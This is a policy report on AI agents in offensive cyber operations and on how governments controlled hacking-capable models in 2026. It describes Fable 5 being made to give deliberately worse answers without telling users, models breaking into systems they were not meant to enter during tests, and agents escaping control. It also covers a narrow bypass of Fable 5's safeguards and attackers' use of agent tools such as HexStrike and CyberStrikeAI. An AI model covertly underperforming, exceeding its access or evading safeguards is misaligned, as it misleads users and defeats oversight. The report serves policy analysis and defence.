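The United States is bringing more private companies into this work. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their AI available on classified systems. In June, the press reported that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations.

That summer, a presidential memorandum ordered a programme under which approved private firms may spy on foreign cybercriminals and attack their systems, under federal control. Firms may target any foreign group that commits cybercrime against American interests, unless it is part of a foreign government or works wholly under one's direction. Officials must assume a group has no connection to a government unless intelligence agencies can clearly show one. A firm could therefore attack a gang that a foreign state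 protects or partly directs. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law, but it does not exclude AI agents.

The article, by an IAPS researcher, proposes eight conditions for using agents in the programme. The government would test each agent on realistic cyber ranges, senior officials would certify it and inform Congress, and the programme would select its targets more narrowly. Operators would monitor the agent in real time, keep tamper-proof records and be able to shut it down. Firms would face stronger penalties for misconduct and would have to report any operation that exceeded its limits.

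These conditions mainly concern an agent that misbehaves. None directly requires a firm to protect its agent from theft, although each approved firm adds a risk of a leak, as each partner in an access programme does. If the firms hold the weights themselves, nobody could end a leak by closing an account. The government could reduce this risk by letting firms use agents only on government machines, or by applying IAPS's security requirements to contractors.

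### Could states check one another?

Agreements to limit weapons usually depend on a way to detect cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agent can be copied without a trace, and a state that deletes one copy in front of inspectors cannot prove that it has no others. Testing does not help much either, because a state could show inspectors a weaker version of an agent and keep the stronger one.

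Inspection would also damage the capabilities it was meant to count. Dubber and Lazar point out that revealing an exploit destroys its value, because the other side can patch the flaw. Giving inspectors full access to an agent would be worse for its owner, because they might steal a copy.

How well states could check a promise depends on what it covers:

| Promise | What other states might see | What they would probably miss |
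|---|---|---|
| Not to build or keep offensive agents | Very large computing projects | Hidden copies, and ordinary models adapted for hacking |
| Not to sell or give agents to abusive governments or proxies | Company records, licensing decisions, and tools recovered after attacks | Secret transfers |
| Not to use agents against hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems | Damage, and traces in the victim's network | Intrusions that nobody has discovered, and sometimes who was responsible |
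| To warn others when an agent escapes control | The warnings, and attacks that nobody warned about | Escapes that cause no visible harm |

Promises about use are easier to check than promises about possession, because an attack leaves evidence with the victim. That evidence may be ambiguous, since IAPS suggests that agents could imitate another group's language and working hours, although it calls this speculative. IAPS recommends that states agree not to use agents against critical infrastructure, and that they set up procedures for reporting and stopping runaway agents. It suggests that the United States and China begin the talks.

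States would find it much harder to give up spying than destructive attacks. In one dataset that IAPS cites, espionage made up about 60 percent of publicly attributed state cyber operations, disruption 28 percent and more serious damage 11 percent. A ban on destructive attacks would therefore affect a much smaller share of states' operations than a ban on all offensive agents, which would also take away a tool for spying.

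Whether states would accept even that depends partly on how useful they think threats are. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to want agents that can threaten a rival's electricity or water. IAPS doubts that such threats work well, because proving access to a rival's power grid prompts the rival to remove that access. It cites a study of rival states between 2000 and 2014 in which cyber operations produced political concessions only 4 percent of the time. If IAPS is right, states would lose little by giving up these threats, but they would have to believe this before agreeing to do so.

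A promise between states to keep agents out of networks such as power grids altogether would be easier to check than a promise not to cause damage. A government that finds a foreign agent in its power grid often cannot tell whether the agent was there to collect information or to prepare an attack. If states had promised only not to cause damage, the state that sent the agent could always claim it was spying. If they had promised to stay out, finding the agent would itself be evidence of a violation. However, this broader promise would also require states to give up some intelligence they now collect.

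## How have governments controlled the release of cyber-capable models?

In June 2026 the United States tried two ways of controlling models that are good at hacking. On 2 June it invited AI companies to show it their strongest models before release. Ten days later it ordered one of those companies to cut off all foreign users, and the company switched off its two newest models worldwide. The European Union already had a law with binding duties for developers, but it does little to restrict who may use a model.

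### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing new models:

- Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack.
- The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
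- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the text, the 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, although press accounts usually describe them as a review before public release, which normally comes later. The government can therefore have a model for a month before any bank or software maker does. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up, so a full 30-day review could take a seventh to a quarter of the time that private defenders would otherwise have.

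The order also directed the Treasury to form a vulnerability clearinghouse within 30 days, with the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent organisations from duplicating scans, confirm the flaws they find, and prioritise repairs. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order's only provision on grants concerns whether existing programmes have money for developing AI that detects flaws. The Glasswing backlog suggests that open-source maintainers need money for repairs more than for detection.

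All of the model review is voluntary. The order states that its section on model releases does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using its separate powers over exports.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected defenders |
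| 12 June | The government orders Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 14 June | 54 security professionals ask the government to reverse the order |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

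According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

The order worked like the deemed-export rule, which also applies to foreign nationals inside the country. A laboratory can follow that rule by checking the nationality of a few dozen staff. Anthropic would have had to check everyone who used Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans too.

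Checking account holders' passports would not have been enough either, because many people use a model indirectly. Suppose an American bank has built a code-checking tool on Fable 5, and one of the programmers who use it is Canadian. Anthropic sees only the bank's account, so the bank itself would have to block the Canadian programmer or stop using the tool. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such indirect access, including automated agents that pass requests to a controlled model. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

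Peter Swire, a law and cybersecurity scholar who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that export controls were merely the legal tool and that the "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Two later reports fit this reading. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. And when Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, it went to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that the government had approved. A rule aimed only at foreigners would not normally require Washington to approve American users. But these users may have needed approval because they employ foreign nationals, so neither report settles whether Swire is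 right.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's tests

The letter to Anthropic did not explain the security concern in detail. Officials later said they feared that hostile groups could bypass the safeguards. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials were particularly worried about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia, and that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The worry had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anyone who found a broad enough way around Fable's safeguards would have gained abilities that Anthropic reserved for selected defenders.

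The bypass that prompted the order, reported by Amazon researchers, was much narrower. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could write the one exploit in Amazon's report.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this result. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, agreed with the company that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after Anthropic added a classifier against the reported technique. But that judgement did not cover whether weaker models could do the same work. The 54 security professionals also said that other models, including Kimi, had equivalent abilities, and anyone with access to those models could check this.

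The government could reply that the next bypass might be worse, and Anthropic itself expects somebody to find a universal one eventually. But every capable hosted model carries that risk, and Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry. A weakness in Fable's safeguards does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and whose users Anthropic had already selected. Officials may have objected to some of those users or had evidence they did not share. On the public evidence, the order took little away from attackers, because they could still download Kimi K2.7 and use it to do everything the Amazon report had shown.

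### What defenders and allies lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Critics cited Mythos Preview's earlier work for Mozilla and Cloudflare. That work shows how useful such models are, but it predates the order and so doesn't show how much harm the interruption did. The direct harm was probably modest, because Anthropic's other models stayed online and Fable's safeguards already blocked much of the advanced security work. Under the repair formula above, with an average repair time of a year, losing 19 days of a six-month head start raises the share of flaws still open from 61 to 64 percent. This calculation assumes that all repair stopped for those 19 days, but some continued.

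The disruption mattered more to organisations that had already built the models into their work. William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security, said the sudden cut-off would cause a "huge logistical problem" for partners in critical industries (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). A security team that might suddenly lose its best tool has reason to keep a second supplier, or to prefer an open-weight model that no government can switch off.

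Wright had not signed the professionals' open letter, but its signatories made a similar case. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. They acknowledged that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but said it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without good reason while adversaries advanced quickly. They wanted the government to lift the controls and commit to an open and scientific process for judging AI risks. Some signatories sell security products and may depend on such models, so they had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic took a similar position, accepting that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

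Allies waited longer than Americans for access. By 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations but was still negotiating access for its international partners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI. Swire argued that the United States harms its own security when it keeps the best defensive tools from allies, since attacks on their infrastructure also affect Americans. Stokel-Walker added that foreign companies might turn to Chinese models, which American providers cannot monitor.

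Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). The export controls may not have been the only cause. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

In a settlement on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them. These promises closely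 resemble the June order's voluntary programme, but Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its newest products. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale.

### The release of GPT-5.6

The same concern arose about OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, but this time before its release. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the public launch and first gave the model only to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The public got the model on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Google then reported that it had given the government early access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

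A delay of this kind harms defenders less than a recall, because nobody has yet built the model into a product and vetted partners can start work while everyone else waits. The delay also keeps the model from attackers during the period when testers are most likely to find serious weaknesses in its safeguards. It still harms defenders who are not on the list of vetted partners, and in June there were no published rules for joining that list.

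### How far agencies have carried out the order

The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework. The order classifies the benchmark. The framework is not classified, but the White House chose not to publish it, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

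| Part of the order | Known progress |
|---|---|
| Classified benchmark and threshold | Secret; officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate" |
| Voluntary early access | OpenAI and Google gave the government early access before the framework was finished; the full list of participants is not public |
| Joint choice of trusted partners | No public list or criteria |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle |
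| No licensing | No licensing scheme under the order, but officials have restricted or delayed models by other means |

Officials have a good reason to keep the test problems secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but secrecy about who may apply for early access is much harder to justify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether even allied governments could become trusted partners. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covered or how officials reached their decisions. A hospital that wants early access therefore cannot tell whether it qualifies, and researchers cannot check whether the chosen partners are the ones that protect the most people.

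Secrecy also favours the companies that the government consults. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and the briefing on 4 August included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Developers who were not invited did not know the rules. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets ahead in AI.

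Participation seems to have been broad, but outsiders cannot measure it. In June the White House was still pressing Meta to join a review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined (Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Such reports are among the few ways outsiders can compare a company's claims with an independent test.

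Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse, started twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. It collects findings from government and industry and ranks them, but it cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The lack of detail on data protection is serious because a central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to an attacker. The NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, also breaks into foreign systems and once lost its own exploits to the Shadow Brokers.

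Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Better prioritisation would be useful because many reports marked as urgent turn out to be minor, but it would not give overloaded maintainers more time to write patches.

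### Newer American proposals

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: a company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The company should also make sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways, which several companies' models had done during tests that summer.

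The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Its controls cover how a company supervises its own models. They could reduce accidents such as the intrusion into Hugging Face, but they do not specify which customers should get a model that writes exploits.

A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role. This is odd, since the June order had asked CISA to get tools to small hospitals and utilities.

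Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could update its rules faster than Congress could, which matters when open-weight models catch up within months. But its members would be judging restrictions on their own products, and they might agree on standards that smaller competitors could not afford to meet.

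When the controls on Fable 5 ended in June, Anthropic called for binding law instead. It wanted strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, and a lasting, transparent process that gives cyber defenders certainty about their access to powerful models.

Officials relied on an export rule because they had no law written for the purpose. The rule sorted people by nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is an attacker. A law could let officials order a narrower remedy, such as fixing a reported bypass by a deadline while approved defenders keep their access. But compulsory testing could favour established companies such as Anthropic, which could afford it more easily than small developers, unless the law applied only to the most capable models.

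### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider.

| | Executive Order 14409 | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
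| Legally binding on developers | No | No | Yes |
| Who tests the model | Government agencies, with secret tests | The company and an outside auditor | The developer; the European Commission can also evaluate it |
| Power to stop a model | None in the order, though export controls remain available | None | The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw it |
| Early access for defenders | Through jointly chosen partners | Not covered | Not covered |

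The European duties are formally stronger, but Csernatoni and Pawlak identify several gaps. The Act has no separate category for agents, and it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it would mostly not cover a state's own offensive agents. The Union's certification rules for digital products also fit agents poorly, because an agent that passes a test may behave differently once a customer connects it to new tools. The American 30-day review has the same weakness, since it takes place before most customers have built anything around the model.

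Csernatoni and Pawlak also object that European rules focus too much on developers. Attackers have repeatedly got around models' safety training, so a company that gives an agent access to its email and files needs its own limits on what the agent may do. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the most dangerous deployments to require approval and documented risk assessments, and they want a shared system for reporting agents that behave abnormally. These duties would apply to hospitals and utilities as well as AI companies, so small operators would need help to meet them.

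European law also cannot give defenders a model that its developer withholds. The Commission can keep an American model out of the European market, but it cannot make Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a European power company when the US government forbids it. The Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act, presented in June 2026, lists cybersecurity as a priority for European frontier AI projects. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect the act to take years to adopt and implement.

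## Can the know-how be contained?

A government can order a company to switch off a model, but it cannot make people forget how to build an agent around another one. Such know-how reaches attackers through several channels, most of which defenders use too:

| Channel | What passes | Who gains most | Possible restriction | What defenders would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and agent designs | Ideas for planning, memory and dividing up work | Attackers who can program | Review before publication | Early warning of what agents can do |
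| Open-source testing agents | A finished scaffold | Attackers with little skill | Giving the code only to vetted users | Cheap tests of their own networks |
| Training environments and attack records | Practice, and examples of successful intrusions | Developers of open-weight models | Sharing within trusted groups | Better defensive agents; evidence about real attacks |
| Capability tests | Problems with automatic grading | The same developers | Keeping the problems secret | Independent checks on companies' claims |
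| Distillation | Some of a closed model's abilities | Rival developers, then anyone who downloads their models | Account checks and classifiers | Small private models trained on a stronger model's answers |
| Theft of weights | All of a model's abilities | States and others with large computers | Fewer copies and tighter access | Little |
| Experts who change employer | Judgement that nobody has written down | Whoever hires them | Confidentiality agreements; export law | Recruits and teachers |

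### Papers and agent designs

Papers on offensive agents usually describe a scaffold and report how often it succeeded in tests. Attackers have many papers and agents to choose from. AppSec Santa, a website about security tools, counted at least 39 open-source agents and 40 academic papers in 2026.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that their prototypes are too weak for real attacks. Happe and colleagues think recent progress has weakened this argument, because a scaffold improves whenever someone connects it to a better model. Cochise, a scaffold that two of them wrote, succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with models from late 2025 onwards as with earlier ones. An improvement of that size would raise a 2 percent success rate to between 32 and 50 percent, with no change to the scaffold's code.

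They advise researchers to test each design with at least two models, to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. If most of the capability comes from the model, withholding the design achieves little. Elaborate scaffolds help weaker models most, so the designs that most need caution are those that make a small open-weight model much better at hacking.

### Testing agents in attackers' hands

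Attackers have adopted several agents built for penetration testers. HexStrike AI, which Mohammad Osama released in 2025, connects a language model to about 150 security tools. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that within hours of the release, attackers were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws. These discussions show interest in the tool, but not that any attacks worked.

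In iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Osama said defenders could use the same automation to detect attacks and patch faster. Osama was already working on a larger version. In January 2026 the code was still public, and programmers had made 1,390 copies of it on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. VPNCentral's *HexStrike AI fork adds BOAZ integration for AI-driven red team workflows* describes one copy with added features for avoiding detection.

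Villager, a free tool from the Chinese company Cyberspike, combines standard penetration-testing programs with a DeepSeek model. People downloaded it almost 11,000 times in two months, according to Security Boulevard's *Chinese-Made Villager AI Pentest Tool Raises Cobalt Strike-Like Concerns* (2025). The security firm Straiker warned that attackers were already using it under the guise of testing, ITPro reports. The download count does not show how many users were attackers.

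The evidence about CyberStrikeAI, which first appeared in November 2025, is more direct. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found it on a server that a suspected Russian-speaking attacker had used against FortiGate devices, which protect company networks. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the attacker carried out the campaign with CyberStrikeAI. The security company NopalCyber says only that the finding suggests an overlap. This caution is reasonable because the attacker got in through weak passwords and exposed management pages, which does not require an elaborate agent.

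By late February 2026, Team Cymru had seen 21 internet addresses running the tool, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. The developer removed a reference to an award from a Chinese government vulnerability database from a GitHub profile, possibly to hide links to Chinese state security. ThreatBook later withdrew the tool, but copies remained, as they did with Artex, so the developers' only effective choice was whether to publish in the first place.

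Withholding such tools would also hurt defenders. Help Net Security's *Lyrie* describes a penetration-testing agent whose developer, OTT Cybersecurity, publishes all of its code. Penetration tests usually take specialists weeks, so a small company that can't afford one may still be able to run such an agent.

A ban on agents built for security testing would also not cover general-purpose agents. Cisco Talos found an attacker who had built an operation on OpenClaw, a general framework for AI agents. Happe and colleagues cite a break-in at Thailand's finance ministry by an attacker who used another open-source scaffold.

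### Five publication rules, one imaginary paper

Suppose a university team finds a better way for an agent to remember what it has already tried on a network. With the same open-weight model, the new design raises the share of successful attempts on a cyber range from 10 to 30 percent. If each attempt costs $42, about what Kimi K3.1 Pro cost in AISI's tests, the average cost of a success falls from $420 to $140. The team could follow any of five rules:

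| Rule | What the team does | Effect on attackers | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Publishes the paper, code and test records at once | They can use the design the same day | Everyone can use and check it |
| Delayed release | Publishes everything after six months | They wait, unless they invent it themselves | They wait too |
| Results without tools | Publishes success rates and the main idea, but no code | Skilled programmers rebuild it; novices wait for somebody's copy | They learn of the threat but struggle to check the results |
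| Sharing with vetted groups | Gives the code to approved testers and security companies | They need a leak | Approved groups benefit; small teams may miss out |
| Coordinated disclosure | Reports the flaws the agent found and publishes after the patches | They lose those flaws but get the design | They get the patches first |

Coordinated disclosure works well for a single flaw because one software maker can fix it. An agent is not aimed at any particular flaw, so there is no single company to warn and no patch to wait for. Happe and colleagues therefore consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible for the agent itself. Its developers should still report the flaws it finds during testing.

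A delay has a similar weakness, because waiting six months doesn't make the design safer. Models will also have improved by then, so the design may be more dangerous when it comes out. The delay is useful only if security companies get the design early and learn to recognise how such an agent behaves.

Publishing results without tools would stop novices for a while. But a clear description of this paper's memory system would reveal most of the design. A vaguer description would protect the design better but leave other researchers unable to tell whether the result was real.

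Sharing with vetted groups causes the same doubt among everyone outside them. A five-person team trained an open-weight model for penetration testing but restricted access to the version that carries out attacks. One reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that the public could not test that version, only something else. The team argued that if five people could build such a model, attackers could too.

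Happe and colleagues want academic publishers to require a statement about each paper's possible misuse. It would cover whether defenders or attackers gain more, what safeguards exist, whether anyone can reverse the release, and how easily others can use the work. The last two points are reasons for caution with the imaginary paper, because nobody could recall its code and anyone with a suitable computer could run it.

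The team should therefore probably publish its results and main idea immediately, share the code with testers and security companies, and set a date for full release. If the design were only about as good as the dozens already available, immediate full release would be better. Export law largely exempts published research, so authors and publishers usually make this decision. Criminals who build agents will ignore any rule that authors and publishers adopt.

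### Practice, tests and attack records

In a training environment, a model tries many times to break into a simulated system, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the successful sequences of actions more likely. Hacking suits this method because computers can run and grade the exercises. Lohn adds that developers can generate useful data from ordinary operations, experiments or AI systems competing against themselves.

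A capability test has the same two components as a training environment, a problem and an automatic grader. ExploitBench, the test on which Kimi K3 did poorly, would make a good training environment because it gives partial credit, so a model could learn from it long before completing a full exploit. Training on the test would also make the model's later scores on it misleading.

Testers can publish their methods, results and a few old problems while keeping the other problems secret. Outsiders then have to trust the grading, but they can still compare models. But secrecy will not stop a determined developer from creating other practice problems. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) mentions a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. A developer could turn each of those vulnerabilities into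 a practice problem.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should build offensive agents themselves, because filtering training data and adding safeguards does nothing against attackers who control an open-weight model. This is a good argument for building training environments but a weaker one for publishing them, because defenders can benefit from the flaws a privately trained agent finds without giving everyone the means to train another.

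Attack records are logs of what an agent tried and what happened next. A model could learn from them which steps to take, and attackers can learn from their own logs. Cisco Talos expects private attack frameworks to improve as AI agents analyse the logs of earlier operations. But Talos also used such logs to study attackers, and Hugging Face published a detailed timeline of the July 2026 intrusion. A reasonable compromise is to publish the sequence of events and signs of intrusion, but share working exploits and full logs only with groups that need them.

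Defenders also need a model that will read the records. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during the July incident after American models' safeguards hindered its work. A private model also reduces the risk of exposing confidential data. In *Why Open-Source AI Pentesting Could Be Your Next Security Incident*, Vanover (2025) warns that testers who connect an agent to a hosted model may send a client's confidential data outside the client's network without approval. Vanover's employer, Horizon3.ai, sells a competing product, but the risk follows from how hosted models work.

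### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many requests to a strong model, the teacher, and stores the answers. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to make those answers more likely. In its simplest form, the training minimises:

loss = −average of log p(teacher's answer | request)

Here p is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that request. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to give the teacher's answer to every request. An answer can include a long series of actions with tools, so a student can learn how to carry out a task as well as facts about it. The developer does not need the teacher's weights.

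A rival that trains a model on Fable 5's answers can copy only the skills those answers reveal. When Fable 5's classifiers pass a hacking request to Opus 4.8, the rival gets the weaker model's answer instead. But much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which Fable 5 makes available to every customer. Blocking answers about hacking therefore reduces what a rival can copy but doesn't eliminate it.

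In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren also treats Chinese distillation of American models as theft. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Even if its count is right, it doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved their models. The lag of four to seven months would look much the same if these companies had relied mainly on their own research.

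Providers can check identities, limit suspicious accounts and use classifiers to detect distillation. These measures could also affect a security company that wants to train a small private model to read confidential logs. Its requests might look much like a rival provider's, since both would send large numbers of systematic questions and save the answers.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a limit that, when it applied, deliberately made the model's answers worse. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company described the limit in a 319-page document but designed the model to give users no notice when it applied.

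Ferren writes that the limit applied to people suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology, and The Next Web (2026) describes Fable 5's restrictions as aimed at Chinese AI laboratories. The original text, which Willison (2026) quotes in *10th June 2026*, was more specific. The hidden limit covered work on developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation was visible to users, as were its safeguards for hacking and biology. The company expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

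AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect their monopolies. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible. According to Anthropic's revised document, these requests now get the same visible fallback as hacking requests. By default, programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal that includes a reason. Willison (2026), in *11th June 2026*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

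Providers may have reason to hide such limits. A rival can learn from a visible block that the provider detects that kind of request, and then try a different one. If the provider instead gives a deliberately poor answer, the rival may train on it and end up with a worse model.

A hidden limit makes a model's answers harder for defenders to interpret. Suppose a security team thinks there is an even chance that a program contains a serious flaw, and that the model would find it 90 percent of the time. If the model finds nothing, the chance of a flaw drops to about 9 percent. But suppose there is also a 20 percent chance that a hidden limit would keep the model from finding anything. The same result then leaves a 22 percent chance of a flaw. If the limit were visible, the team would know that it needed another tool.

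Anthropic's hidden limit did not cover security work, so there is no evidence that it misled defenders in this way. But once a company has hidden one limit, security teams have more reason to wonder whether it has hidden others. Ferren warns that allies will not adopt an American model if its developer can silently weaken it. Providers can avoid this problem by blocking openly and reviewing suspicious accounts afterwards, though this gives distillers more information.

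### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. A stolen copy of Fable 5's weights would run without the model's classifiers, and no provider could switch it off. Stolen access to a hosted model is a smaller loss. Ferren cites reports that unauthorised people had used restricted models before the June order, but the models' provider could cut them off.

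To protect weights, a company has to secure every machine that stores or runs them, including those of licensed hosts. It can encrypt the files, keep few copies, require two people to approve access, and watch for employees who misuse their access. It can also limit how much data leaves the machines, which slows the theft of a large model's weights but still lets text answers through because they are much smaller. A thief limited to 10 gigabytes a day would need 150 days to copy 1.5 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3's weights. At 1 terabyte a day, the theft would take a day and a half. This limit does not help if an employee can carry the weights out on a storage device.

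Current security practice is not enough to stop the strongest attackers. In its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities with a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Stealing the weights would also give the state the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other widely available models. Still, its security falls short of what IAPS recommends for states' own agents, which is protection designed to withstand leading state hackers.

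Protecting weights hinders defenders less than any other restriction on know-how, because those who use the model over the internet are unaffected. It may slow a developer's own research, and it prevents a bank from running a closed model on its own machines.

### Experts and the skill they carry

Specialists take knowledge with them when they change jobs, including which approaches failed and how to recognise a result that is too good to be true. Senior AI researchers move openly between rivals. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2026, according to Goldman. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an expert to take files or reveal a secret method, but the expert still leaves with years of experience. Skills can also spread without a change of employer, as when state hackers moonlight for criminal gangs.

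Strict limits on hiring would hurt defenders, who are already short of people. Happe and colleagues cite an estimate that the world lacks 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. They also warn that agents are taking over the simple tasks beginners used to learn from. If companies stop training beginners, defenders may eventually have too few experts to notice when an agent is wrong.

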